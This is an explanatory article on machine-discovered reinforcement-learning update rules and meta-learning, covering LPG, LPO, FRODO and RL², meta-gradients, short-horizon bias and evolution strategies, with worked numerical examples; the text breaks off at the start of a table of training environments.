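# Machine-discovered learning algorithms and reinforcement-learning update rules

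## Learning rules, and what it means for a machine to find one

A learning algorithm is a procedure a computer system uses to change itself based on experience. In most current work the system is a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. The network learns by repeatedly computing a change to its parameters from some experience and applying that change. The update rule is the procedure that turns experience into the change. People usually write this rule themselves, but since the late 1980s some researchers have had a machine search for all or part of it. The search may return a trained neural network, a formula or a short program, and the result is called a discovered rule. The field that studies such searches is called meta-learning, or "learning to learn".

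Much of this research concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by acting and receiving rewards instead of by copying labelled examples. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* that one reason for the interest is that reinforcement learning is prone to instability and often borrows algorithms from other branches of machine learning that then need adapting.

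The learning system is the agent, and θ stands for its parameters. At each moment the agent is in some state, such as a position in a maze, and its policy, written π, gives the probability of each available action. After each action the environment supplies a new state and a reward, a single number. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given moment on. Later rewards are usually discounted, which means multiplying them by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that is ten steps away counts as about 0.35. A good policy has a high expected return. Because rewards can come long after the actions that earned them, most agents also keep a value function, which predicts the return from a given state.

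### A hand-designed update in numbers

The textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* gives the simplest rule for improving such a prediction:

$$V(S) \leftarrow V(S) + \alpha\,[\,R + \gamma V(S') - V(S)\,]$$

Here V(S) is the agent's current value for the state it has just left, R the reward it received, S′ the state it arrived in, and α a step size. Suppose the old value is 0, the reward is 1, the discount γ is 0.9 and the value of the next state is 2. The target, R + γV(S′), is then 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. The old value is 2.8 below the target, so with a step size of 0.1 the rule raises it to 0.28. If the agent makes the same transition again and the next state's value has not changed, the gap is 2.52 and the value rises to 0.532.

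The 2 in this sum is only a prediction. Bootstrapping means updating one prediction towards a target that contains another, and its advantage is speed. The chapter's example is a driver who expects a 30-minute trip home and, after 25 minutes in a traffic jam, expects to need another 25. A bootstrapping method moves the original estimate towards 50 minutes at once, while a method that waits for the true outcome cannot correct it until the driver is home. The disadvantage is that a bad prediction for one state distorts the predictions for the states before it.

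The rule's author fixed the meaning of every symbol in advance. The target of 2.8 is one unit of reward already received plus a forecast of what follows, discounted for one step of delay. Someone who has never seen the agent can therefore predict what a change to the rule would do. For example, if γ is set to 0, the target drops to 1 and the agent learns to predict only the next reward. If training goes wrong, an engineer can check the reward, the discount and the forecast separately.

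Values alone do not choose actions. Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly, with the help of a gradient, which is a list of slopes: for each parameter, how fast some quantity rises or falls as that parameter changes. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the common estimator as

$$\hat g = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\,[\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\,\hat A_t\,]$$

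The first factor is the direction in parameter space that makes the chosen action more probable. The second, the advantage, measures how much better the action turned out than the agent's value for that state. The update makes the action more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. In the worked example, the agent predicted 0 and the target was 2.8, a gap of 2.8. An actor-critic method, which trains a policy (the actor) alongside a value function (the critic), can use this gap as its advantage.

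A large step in this direction can wreck a policy that was working. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used method from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), limits the damage. It computes the ratio r of an action's new probability to its old one, then maximises the smaller of $r\hat A$ and $\text{clip}(r, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\hat A$, where the clip function keeps r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε = 0.2 and the action's advantage $\hat A$ is 2, raising r from 1 to 1.2 lifts the objective from 2 to 2.4. Beyond 1.2 the objective stays at 2.4, so the agent gains nothing from raising r further.

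An objective of this kind, with its sign reversed, is a loss, a number that training is meant to reduce. The optimiser then turns the gradient of the loss into a change in the weights. The simplest optimiser, gradient descent, subtracts a fixed multiple of the gradient from the weights. Adam, a common hand-designed alternative, also keeps running averages of past gradients and scales the step for each weight separately.

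### Two loops

When a machine searches for a rule, training happens at two levels. In the inner loop an agent starts from fresh parameters θ₀, gathers experience, and changes under the current rule until it reaches its final parameters θ_N. That whole course is one lifetime. The outer loop looks at how well agents did and changes the rule. If the rule is a neural network, researchers call it a meta-network and write η for its weights, the meta-parameters. Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, state the aim of the search as

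$$\eta^* = \arg\max_\eta\; \text{mean}_{\,\mathcal{E},\,\theta_0}\; G(\theta_N)$$

The outer loop searches for the meta-parameters η that give the highest return G at the end of a lifetime, averaged over a collection of environments $\mathcal{E}$ and over the agents' random starting points. It updates η using either derivatives taken through the agents' own updates or random trial variations of η. After the search, researchers freeze η and use the rule to train new agents, much as they would use PPO.

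People still choose the environments, define the reward inside G, and decide which quantities the rule receives and what form its output takes. The form of the output determines how much of the standard learning algorithm remains.

### Three places for a learned part

A meta-network can supply the targets, or the whole loss, that the agent trains on. Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), the rule that Oh and colleagues discovered, is the standard example; DiscoRL, a later rule discovered across 103 environments, works at the same point. LPG receives the reward, a flag for the end of an episode, the discount, the probability of the chosen action, and the agent's predictions for the current and the next state. It outputs a number $\hat\pi$, which sets how strongly to push the probability of the chosen action up or down, and a target $\hat y$ for the agent's predictions. People still write the frame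 into which these outputs go:

$$\Delta\theta \propto \mathbb{E}\,[\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s)\,\hat\pi \;-\; \alpha_y \nabla_\theta D_{KL}(y_\theta(s)\,\|\,\hat y)\,]$$

The first term is the policy gradient with $\hat\pi$ in place of the advantage. The second moves the agent's prediction $y$ towards $\hat y$ by reducing $D_{KL}$, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The framework does not specify what $y$ predicts.

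*Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online* (2020) uses a simpler design, in which the contrast with the worked example is easiest to see. Its meta-network is an LSTM, a recurrent network that processes a sequence item by item and carries a memory forward. The LSTM receives the reward, the discount and the value of the next state, which were 1, 0.9 and 2 in the worked example. The human-designed formula must return 2.8 for these inputs. The LSTM may return a different target, which also depends on the rest of the sequence and need not split into a reward part and a forecast part.

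A machine can also learn only the penalty that discourages a policy update from moving too far, called the drift function. In the theoretical framework of Mirror Learning, the agent maximises the expected value of its actions minus this drift. According to Goldie and colleagues, a valid drift function must never be negative, and its value and slope must both be zero when the policy has not changed. PPO fits this framework, with a drift of $\text{ReLU}([\,r - \text{clip}(r, 1\pm\epsilon)\,]\,A)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With ε = 0.2, an advantage of 2 and a ratio of 1.5, the unpenalised objective is 3.0 and the drift is (1.5 − 1.2) × 2 = 0.6, which leaves 2.4, the same value that clipping gave.

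Learned Policy Optimisation (LPO) replaces that formula in PPO with a neural network. Its designers built the three conditions into the network's structure. All its inputs are zero when r = 1, and it has no constant terms that could make the output non-zero there. According to *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2024), LPO therefore inherits the framework's guarantee of steady improvement and eventual convergence to the best return. The guarantee covers the idealised algorithm, not a finite network that learns from samples. People still write the advantage, the value function behind it and the optimiser, and the search determines only when and how strongly to hold an update back.

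The third position is the optimiser. A learned optimiser is a meta-network that receives the gradient of a given loss and outputs weight changes. OPEN, which Goldie and colleagues include in their comparison, works on each parameter of the agent separately. Its inputs are the parameter's value, the gradient of the PPO objective for that parameter, several running averages of past gradients, and features such as how far training has progressed. People still write the entire PPO loss, including the clipping and the calculation of advantages from rewards.

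A learned optimiser keeps the human-written loss, while a learned loss or target replaces all or part of it. This difference affects how easily someone can tell what an agent was trained to do. With a learned optimiser, an engineer can compute the loss at any point in training, say what each term means, and switch to Adam without changing the stated objective. LPG has no such loss, because the meta-network outputs the quantity that the agent's parameters move towards. The human objective appears only in the return that the outer loop maximised. LPO is in between, because the part of its objective that favours better actions remains readable but the penalty is learned.

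A readable loss is still weaker evidence than it seems. The outer loop scored OPEN by its agents' final return, not by how far it lowered the PPO loss. OPEN receives the gradient as one of its inputs, but its updates don't have to lower the loss. The updates are also slightly random, to encourage the agent to explore.

### Agents that contain their own learning

Another line of research also produces machine-made learning, but not a rule that anyone can extract and reuse. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network that receives, at every step, the current state, its previous action, the reward and a signal for the end of an episode. The network plays several episodes of one task before the task changes, and it keeps its memory between them. An ordinary hand-written algorithm slowly adjusts the weights to maximise the reward over the whole series. To score well,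 the network must explore early and later exploit what it has found. After training, the weights can stay fixed while the network adapts to new tasks through its activations, the temporary numbers it computes from its inputs and holds in memory.

This works well on small problems. Duan and colleagues tested the network on bandit problems, in which a player repeatedly chooses among slot-machine arms with unknown odds. With 5 arms and 10 pulls, it collected an average reward of 6.7, against 6.6 for the Gittins index, a classical method with an optimality proof. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, it fell behind, at 438.9 against 463.7. The same architecture matched the Gittins index when trained to imitate it, so the shortfall lies in the slow outer training rather than in what the network can represent. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) compared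 such networks with the mathematically optimal learner on 10 prediction tasks and 4 bandit tasks. The networks' behaviour was nearly indistinguishable from the optimal learner's, and their memory states corresponded closely to the statistics it would keep, such as counts of wins and losses for each arm.

A system like this learns, and in a sense it contains a learning algorithm, but the same weights encode both how to learn and how to act. Oh and colleagues use this to distinguish LPG from RL² and its relatives, which do not clearly separate agent from algorithm, so what they learn is tied to a single agent architecture. LPG receives only rewards, probabilities and predictions, never the agent's raw observations or the identity of its actions, so it can train an agent with a different network in a different game. Both LPG and RL² are recurrent networks, but LPG writes its results into the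 weights of another system, while RL² writes them into its own memory. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that black-box methods like RL² tend to adapt faster than those built on gradient descent, though it also cites the criticism that they easily overfit to their training environments.

### Where the idea came from

The idea that a machine might improve how it learns goes back at least to Schmidhuber's diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning, or on learning how to learn* (1987). The thesis applied genetic programming, a search that breeds computer programs by mutation and selection, to itself, so that the search would evolve better methods of search, with further levels stacked on top. In a retrospective, *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987* (2026), Schmidhuber describes these as the first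 concrete algorithms for recursive self-improvement. He acknowledged in the thesis's abstract, however, that the computers available were clearly too weak and that the experiments showed no concrete case of self-reference. A narrower proposal followed in a technical report of 1990. *Learning a synaptic learning rule* (Bengio, Bengio and Cloutier, 1991) treated the rule that changes a connection between two neurons as a function whose parameters could be fitted by gradient descent or a genetic algorithm. The function used only information available at the connection and was the same for many neurons. Part of their aim was to find a rule that a brain might plausibly use.

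Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016) introduced the modern form of the learned optimiser in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*. They trained an LSTM to turn gradients into weight changes, and it beat Adam and other standard optimisers on the kinds of problem it had trained on. Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018), in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, moved the outer loop inside the training of a single agent. They kept a hand-written actor-critic update, but while the agent played, the machine tuned two numbers in it, the discount factor and a parameter that controls how much the update bootstraps. This set a new record at the time on 57 Atari games. In a small demonstration, a chain of states alternated between a dependable reward of 0.1 and pure random noise. The method learned a high discount factor for the dependable states and a low one for the noisy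 states, in effect removing the noise from the forecast. This solution is easy to interpret because people had already defined what the discount factor does. Later searches let the machine determine more of the formula, but Oh and colleagues found that every earlier attempt to discover a reinforcement learning rule had kept the hand-defined value function, which LPG does without.

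## How a learning rule is trained: the outer loop

The outer loop needs a score for a whole learning rule. The objective that Oh and colleagues set for Learned Policy Gradient (LPG) is the agents' final return, averaged over environments and starting parameters. Nobody can compute that average exactly, so the outer loop estimates it from a sample of M lifetimes:

$$\text{score}(\eta)\approx\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} G\big(\theta_N^{(i)}\big)$$

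Each term is the return of one agent after all N of its updates, and each lifetime has its own environment and random initialisation. Averaging over lifetimes stops the search from settling on a rule that works only in a single maze or from a lucky initialisation. The LPG settings in *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* use 512 parallel lifetimes, each with 64 copies of its environment.

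Only the final policy counts towards this score, so a rule is not penalised if its agents play badly halfway through training. The meta-parameters η affect G only indirectly, through N successive updates to the agent. To improve η, the outer loop has to estimate how a small change in the rule would alter the final agent. It can differentiate through the N updates, or it can try variations of the rule and compare the results.

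### Differentiating through the agent's updates

A meta-gradient is the derivative of the agent's later performance with respect to the meta-parameters η. It usually exists because most update rules are differentiable, so a small change in η slightly changes the agent's parameters after one update, which in turn slightly changes them after the next. Automatic differentiation, software that applies the chain rule to a program, can compute this effect through the whole sequence of updates.

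In the simplest case, the agent has one parameter, θ = 2, and the inner loss is ½θ², whose slope is θ. The rule is gradient descent and only its step size is learned, so η is a single number, starting at 0.1. One round of the outer loop goes as follows.

1. The agent updates: θ′ = θ − ηθ = 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.8.
2. The outer loss, here the same formula at the new parameter, is ½ × 1.8² = 1.62.
3. The outer loss changes by 1.8 per unit of θ′, and θ′ changes by −2 per unit of η, so the meta-gradient is 1.8 × (−2) = −3.6.
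4. The outer loop takes a meta-step of size 0.1 against this slope: η = 0.1 + 0.1 × 3.6 = 0.46.

If the agent starts again from θ = 2 with the new step size, one update moves θ to 1.08 and the outer loss falls to about 0.58.

With more than one update, η acts on the result several times over. The chain rule gives a recursion for the total effect:

$$\frac{d\theta_{i+1}}{d\eta}=\frac{\partial\theta_{i+1}}{\partial\theta_i}\,\frac{d\theta_i}{d\eta}+\frac{\partial\theta_{i+1}}{\partial\eta}$$

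The first term carries forward η's influence through earlier updates, and the second adds its direct influence on the current one. In the example with η = 0.1, a second update takes the agent from 1.8 to 1.62. The first term is 0.9 × (−2) = −1.8 and the second is also −1.8, so their sum is −3.6. The outer loss is now ½ × 1.62² ≈ 1.31 and the meta-gradient is 1.62 × (−3.6) ≈ −5.83. K updates require K applications of the recursion.

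The factor 0.9 is 1 − ηc, where c is the curvature of the inner loss, which is 1 here. Curvature is a second derivative, so a meta-gradient involves gradients of gradients. In a network with many parameters, the curvature becomes a square table, the Hessian, with an entry for every pair of parameters. The recursion multiplies by one such factor per update, so a hundred updates with a factor of 0.9 leave about 0.00003 of the original influence. If a bad step size makes the factor −2, twenty updates multiply the influence by about a million. The danger is greatest early in the search, when the rule is still close to random and the agents' training can be chaotic.

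Reinforcement learning adds a difficulty that the example hides. The return depends on an environment with no known formula, so nobody can differentiate it directly. Oh and colleagues instead apply an ordinary policy gradient to the updated agent:

$$\Delta\eta \propto \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{E}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta_0}\,[\,\nabla_\eta \log \pi_{\theta_N}(a|s)\,G\,]$$

The two 𝔼 signs are averages over environments and starting parameters. The updated agent plays, and the outer loop changes η so that the agent's updates would have made well-rewarded actions more probable. The search for a new reinforcement learning method therefore uses a hand-written one, whose noisy estimates affect η. Oh and colleagues also needed extra regularising terms and separate learning rates for each environment to keep the search stable.

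### Why the chain is cut short

Nobody carries this out over the whole lifetime of a realistic agent. In practice, the agent makes K updates, with K much smaller than N, and the outer loop computes the meta-gradient for the agent at that point and revises η. The agent then continues from where it was, a procedure called truncation. In the LPG settings above, K is 5 and each update uses 20 time-steps of play, so a window covers 100 time-steps in each copy of the environment. Some of Oh and colleagues' training episodes last up to 2,000 time-steps. The search therefore repeatedly maximises the return a few updates ahead, as a stand-in for the return at the end of training.

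*Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) showed how badly such a stand-in can mislead. It studied a much simpler search, for a good schedule of learning rates (step sizes) and momentum (the share of each step that carries over into the next). The test problem was a bowl-shaped loss in 1,000 dimensions, steep in some directions and shallow in others, with random noise in every gradient. A schedule tuned for the loss after 250 steps reached a final loss of 4.25, while a greedy schedule that minimised the loss one step ahead reached 63.86. Even the best constant learning rate and momentum did better than the greedy schedule, with a final loss of 42.19.

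The cause is a conflict between the steep and shallow directions. Noise keeps perturbing the parameters along the steep directions, and lowering the learning rate reduces this effect immediately. The total loss then drops sharply, so any search that looks only a few steps ahead lowers the rate early. But progress along the shallow directions depends on keeping the rate high for a long time, so lowering it early slows that progress. The better schedule kept the rate high for about 50 steps, during which the loss along the steep directions hardly fell, and then lowered the rate. When Wu and colleagues removed the noise, the greedy schedule matched the long-horizon one. The one-parameter example above has neither noise nor a second direction, and η = 1 is the best step size there for any number of updates.

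Wu and colleagues found the same effect in real networks. They fitted decay schedules for a small network that classifies handwritten digits, with horizons from 100 to 20,000 steps. After 20,000 steps of training, the training loss with the 100-step schedule was more than a thousand times the loss with the 20,000-step schedule. In another experiment, the outer loop adjusted the learning rate during training by looking five steps ahead, as in the LPG settings. It soon cut the rate to a very small value, whatever the starting rate, and progress slowed. When the whole look-ahead used a single batch of data, which removes the noise, the rates instead became so large that training was unstable.

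Wu and colleagues gave the outer loop far more computation than is practical, so that any failure would come from the short horizon rather than a poor search. A better search for the same short-horizon goal can therefore make the trained network worse. But their experiments tuned only about two numbers in supervised learning, and did not test a learned reinforcement learning rule. They argue that learned algorithms have the same problem, because such an algorithm can contain a learning-rate schedule without a parameter of that name. Exploration is an obvious counterpart in reinforcement learning, because it usually reduces reward at first and increases it later.

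### The memory cost and mixed-mode differentiation

Memory is one of the main reasons for short windows. The recursion above is forward-mode differentiation, which can run alongside the agent's training and stores only the latest derivative. It suits a single step size, but the computation and memory it needs grow with the number of meta-parameters, and a meta-network has thousands or more. Reverse-mode differentiation works backwards from the final score and finds the derivatives for all meta-parameters in one pass, but it must keep the intermediate values of the whole computation in memory until the backward pass reaches them.

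The memory needed for K updates grows as K × (A + P), where A is the space for one update's activations (intermediate values) and P is the space for the agent's parameters and optimiser state. Gradient checkpointing, a standard remedy, stores only the parameters and optimiser state at each update and recomputes the activations when the backward pass needs them. This reduces the memory to A + K × P but requires extra computation. If A were 10 gigabytes, P 1 gigabyte and K 8, the total would drop from 88 gigabytes to 18, of which activations would take up 10.

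*Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* (Kemaev, Calian and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to shrink A as well. At each update, the backward pass multiplies a list of numbers v by the Hessian H. Standard software does this by running backwards through the gradient calculation, which was itself a backward pass, and it has to store the intermediate values of both. Because the Hessian is symmetric, vH and Hv contain the same numbers, but Hv is easier to compute. It is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction v, so software can compute it by running forward through the gradient calculation, discarding each intermediate value after use.

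The loss ½(3a² + 2ab + b²), with parameters a and b, illustrates the equivalence. Its gradient is (3a + b, a + b), and the rows of its Hessian are (3, 1) and (1, 1). With v = (1, 2), multiplying by the Hessian from either side gives (5, 3). Raising a by 1 and b by 2 also changes the gradient by (5, 3), so the product can be found without writing out the Hessian. The outer computation still runs backwards from update to update, but the calculation inside each update runs forwards, which is why the method is called "mixed-mode".

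Kemaev and colleagues tested the method on language models of 57 to 306 million parameters in three meta-learning tasks: learning a step size for each parameter, learning the starting weights, and learning how much each training example should count. In about 80% of the configurations, the method cut the memory for activations by roughly three quarters. The median time saving was 12%. Across a wider range of models, from 44 million to 16 billion parameters, the memory saving levelled off at about 10-fold on GPUs and 23- to 25-fold on TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips. Part of the gain comes from a separate change, used only in the new method's runs, that saves the inner gradients instead of recomputing them. The memory figures also leave out the stored checkpoints, which still grow with K.

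The resulting meta-gradient is exact, so the method doesn't add to the truncation bias, but it doesn't remove it either. The freed memory allows a larger agent or a longer window, although computing time still rises in proportion to K and the products of a long chain are as chaotic as before. The technique has already been used in reinforcement learning, where Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) list it among the optimisations that let them run the search for DiscoRL with hundreds of agents in parallel.

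### Evolution strategies

The other approach treats a whole lifetime as a black box that takes in a rule and returns a score. Evolution strategies (ES) add random noise to the meta-parameters, train agents with each altered rule, and move η towards the alterations that scored well. With F for the score, ε for a list of random numbers from a normal distribution and σ for the size of the disturbance, the estimator is

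$$\nabla_\eta\,\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\,[F(\eta+\sigma\epsilon)] = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\,[F(\eta+\sigma\epsilon)\,\epsilon]$$

Each disturbance counts in proportion to the score it achieved, so the average points towards better rules. A common refinement tests every disturbance together with its mirror image and uses the difference between the two scores:

$$\frac{\epsilon}{2\sigma}\,[\,F(\eta+\sigma\epsilon)-F(\eta-\sigma\epsilon)\,]$$

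In the step-size example, this method gives the same slope as before. Let F be the negative of the outer loss after one update, with η = 0.1, σ = 0.1 and a draw of ε = 1. The two trial step sizes are then 0.2 and 0. With 0.2, the agent moves from 2 to 1.6 and F is −1.28. With 0, it stays at 2 and F is −2. Dividing the difference in F, 0.72, by the difference in step size, 0.2, gives 3.6. This is the earlier meta-gradient with its sign reversed, because F is the negative of the loss. Other draws of ε would give different values, but here the average is 3.6.

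This calculation uses only the two final scores, whether the agent's training took 1 update or 100,000. Its memory use therefore doesn't grow with the length of the lifetime, and it needs no Hessian. F can be the return at the very end of training, which is what the outer loop is meant to maximize. The environment and the rule need not be differentiable either, because the noise smooths the objective. The estimator approximates the gradient of the average score in a small neighbourhood of η.

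ES needs many samples because each trial yields a single number, and for a learning rule each trial is a complete training run. In a lifetime of 1,000 agent updates, a meta-gradient search with a window of five updates can revise the rule 200 times, while ES revises it once, after the lifetime is over. Each random perturbation also tests only one direction out of as many as there are meta-parameters. In *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) cite a theoretical result that the number of steps needed for general non-smooth problems grows in proportion to the number of parameters, though they argue that in practice the difficulty of the problem matters, not the parameter count. The number of parameters is not much of a problem for the learned drift function LPO, which has eight inputs and one hidden layer of 128 units, or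 little more than a thousand weights.

Salimans and colleagues used ES to train agents directly, not to find rules, but their results give a rough idea of how it trades data for computation. On most Atari games, ES needed 3 to 10 times as much data as A3C, a standard actor-critic method, to match its final performance. It cut computation by roughly a factor of three because it had no backward pass and no value function. It was also easy to run on many machines, because machines that share random seeds in advance can reconstruct each other's perturbations and need to send only their scores. With 1,440 workers, they trained a simulated humanoid to walk in under 10 minutes. They also note that the noise in an ordinary policy gradient grows nearly in proportion to the number of time-steps in an episode, while the corresponding term for ES doesn't depend on episode length. This is useful in an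 outer loop because the relevant time span is a whole lifetime.

### Rules that depend on the time left

If short windows hide long-term effects from the search, a rule found with ES should be able to use strategies that a rule found with meta-gradients misses. *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* tested this with rules that can take account of how much training time is left. N now stands for the total number of interactions an agent will have with its environment, and n for the number it has had so far. TA-LPG is LPG with two extra inputs, n/N, which gives the agent's position in its lifetime, and log N, which gives the lifetime's length. TA-LPO is LPO with a second copy of its inputs multiplied by n/N. These products are still zero when the policy has not changed, so TA-LPO keeps the convergence guarantee.

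When one rule is trained on many tasks with evolution strategies, the returns may differ in scale. If they are around 100 in one environment and around 1 in another, differences in the first will outweigh differences in the second. To give every task equal weight, the researchers tested each random change to the rule's parameters and the opposite change on the same randomly chosen task, and recorded only which of the two did better.

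The LPG variants were trained on randomly generated grid worlds with lifetimes of varying length and tested on other grid worlds, with 5 separately trained rules and 128 test seeds. The first comparison used ES to train both LPG and TA-LPG, so only their time inputs differed. TA-LPG had the higher final return at every lifetime length, and on a task with sparse rewards it reached the maximum in an eighth of the steps that LPG needed. TA-LPG's agents kept their behaviour random for longer when they had longer lifetimes. At the same step, agents with longer lifetimes usually scored lower than agents with shorter ones, but they overtook them later. Adding a hand-made learning-rate schedule to plain LPG made no significant difference.

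In the second comparison, both rules had the time inputs and only the outer loop differed. TA-LPG trained with meta-gradients earned a lower return than the ES version at every lifetime length. The size of its updates changed with n/N, but the pattern was much the same for short and long lifetimes, so the rule made no consistent use of log N. This is consistent with short-horizon bias. Exploring lowers return over the next few updates by about the same amount however much time remains, and its benefit comes after the updates that the meta-gradient covers.

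The researchers trained TA-LPO on a single game, a simplified Space Invaders, and tested it on a suite of similar small games and on simulated robots, with three seeds each. It significantly outperformed both LPO and PPO on a wide range of these tasks, though often only towards the end of training. Its learned objective changes over the agent's lifetime. At the start it tends to raise the probability of actions the agent has tried, which keeps behaviour varied, and at the end it tends to lower that probability.

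This is good evidence that the choice of outer loop can determine what kind of rule a search finds. It is weaker evidence that ES is better in general, since the direct comparison covers one architecture, small grid worlds and a short window. The search for DiscoRL later used meta-gradients on a far larger scale. Goldie and colleagues cite the result, but in their own comparison they trained LPG with meta-gradients and their other neural-network rules with ES, to cover both methods.

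### Discovery within a single lifetime

The searches described so far all train many agents to produce a rule, then freeze it. *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online* describes FRODO, a system that instead learns the objective while training a single agent in one environment. A meta-network supplies targets, and the agent makes five updates towards them. The outer loop then evaluates the updated agent on new experience with a standard hand-written loss and adjusts the meta-network. The agent continues training without restarting, and its objective keeps changing until training ends.

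Two small experiments show what the meta-network can learn during training. In a game where a paddle must catch a falling pellet, each inner update received only three steps of play, too few to show how the game would end, but the outer loss used the complete return. FRODO learned to play perfectly, which no agent that looks only three steps ahead can do, so its targets must have come to include predictions of later events, a form of bootstrapping. In the other experiment, FRODO predicted rewards in a short chain of states where one reward switched between 0 and −1 every 960 time-steps. Its predictions had a lower average error than those of the standard temporal-difference method at each of the six settings tried, mainly because they recovered faster after a switch.

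In the larger test, FRODO was trained separately on each of 57 Atari games, for 16 billion frames per game. It learned more slowly at first than IMPALA, the hand-designed actor-critic method that also supplied its outer loss, but finished with a higher median score. In the eight games the researchers examined more closely, the learned target changed during training and differed from game to game, and it stayed close to the hand-written target only in Pong.

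This kind of search needs no collection of training environments, and the rule can change to suit the agent's current stage of learning. It is also fragile, because a bad objective can ruin the only agent, whereas a search over many lifetimes can correct the mistake in the next lifetime. When the meta-network defined the whole loss instead of a target, performance was poor on every game. Even with targets, FRODO needed a human-designed penalty that pushed each target towards the next reward plus the discounted target for the following step. Performance dropped significantly without the penalty, and was also worse when the penalty was ten times as strong.

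Researchers search for a frozen rule such as LPG once, and can then test it on new environments, publish its weights and compare two agents that it trained. FRODO has to repeat the search in every run, and each run has its own sequence of objectives. The meta-network at the end of training shows what the agent was learning from at that point, but tracing how the agent developed would require the meta-parameters from every stage. TA-LPG and TA-LPO also change their objective during training, but the change is part of the frozen rule, so anyone with the weights can work out in advance how the rule will respond to the same experience early or late in an agent's lifetime.

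## Learned Policy Gradient: a rule that decides what the agent should predict

In Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), which Oh and colleagues published in 2020, the outer loop has to discover both what is worth predicting and how to use the predictions to improve the policy. To their knowledge, Oh and colleagues were the first to discover an entire update rule in this sense. LPG has no equivalent of the human-written penalty that FRODO needed to keep its targets close to an ordinary forecast of reward.

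Learning what to predict and learning how to use the predictions depend on each other. A prediction changes the agent's behaviour only if the rule uses it, and using it helps only once it carries some information about the future. A randomly initialised rule starts with neither informative predictions nor a useful way to apply them. Even later in the search, a change in what the agent predicts affects its policy only indirectly, several updates afterwards.

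### One update, step by step

An LPG agent computes a policy π and a prediction vector y for each state. The vector has 30 entries between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. This format comes partly from distributional reinforcement learning, in which an agent predicts the probability of each range of returns instead of only the average, but the entries in LPG have no preassigned meaning.

An update during the search goes as follows.

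1. The agent plays 20 time-steps in each of 64 parallel copies of its environment.
2. For each time-step, the rule receives the reward, a flag for the end of an episode, the discount, the probability of the chosen action, and the agent's predictions for the current and the next state.
3. A small network compresses each of the two prediction vectors into a single number.
4. An LSTM with 256 units processes the time-steps in reverse order, from the last to the first.
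5. For each time-step, the LSTM outputs a number $\hat\pi$ and a 30-entry target $\hat y$.
6. The agent changes its parameters according to these outputs.

The reverse order suits the task because the merit of an action depends on what comes after it. A hand-written program that adds up discounted rewards also works backwards, carrying a running total. The LSTM carries a memory instead, and the search determines what that memory holds. The designers reset the memory at the end of each episode. In preliminary experiments, this helped the rule work in new environments because it made patterns specific to one environment harder to exploit.

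The last step uses the update equation from the first section:

$$\Delta\theta \propto \mathbb{E}\,[\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s)\,\hat\pi \;-\; \alpha_y \nabla_\theta D_{KL}(y_\theta(s)\,\|\,\hat y)\,]$$

The sign of $\hat\pi$ in the first term determines whether the chosen action becomes more or less probable. Suppose an agent has two equally likely actions and stores one score for each. With a step size of 1 and $\hat\pi$ = 0.8, the update raises the chosen action's score by 0.4 and lowers the other by 0.4, so the probability of the chosen action rises from 0.5 to about 0.69. With $\hat\pi$ = −0.8, that probability falls to about 0.31.

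The other term changes the prediction. The divergence is

$$D_{KL}(y\,\|\,\hat y)=\sum_i y_i \log\frac{y_i}{\hat y_i}$$

and it is zero only when the two vectors agree. For a vector with three entries, a prediction of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and a target of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) give a divergence of about 0.092. Halfway to the target, at (0.6, 0.25, 0.15), it is down to about 0.024. The minus sign makes the update reduce the divergence, and the coefficient $\alpha_y$ sets how much weight this gets relative to the policy.

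Advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard hand-designed method, is a special case of this form that uses the advantage in place of $\hat\pi$ and trains an ordinary value function. *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design* (Jackson, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) notes that LPG can represent A2C but not PPO, which depends on clipping and on repeated passes over the same data. The search can therefore find rules that differ greatly from A2C in what they predict and how they assign credit, but only within the family of single policy-gradient steps.

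### How the rule can work in a game it has never met

LPG receives neither observations nor the identity of actions, so its input has the same format whether the agent steps left in a maze or fires a shot in an Atari game.

The gradient supplies the missing information. Once the rule has returned $\hat\pi$ = 0.8, the gradient through the agent's own network identifies which weights make that action more probable in that state. The same rule can therefore train agents with any number of actions, whether the agent is a table with one row per state or a large network that processes images.

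This restriction also guards against overfitting. A rule that received positions on the grid could learn where the rewards tend to be in its training mazes, which would be useless elsewhere. However, the restriction also means that LPG cannot directly recognise that a state is new to the agent or that two actions are alike. It could get such information only through the agent's predictions. *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* suggests that the prediction vector might, for instance, encode how often the agent visits a state.

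### Fifteen toy environments

The training set consists of three families of environments with five variants each.

| Family | Task | Agent | Length of an episode | Lifetime in time-steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
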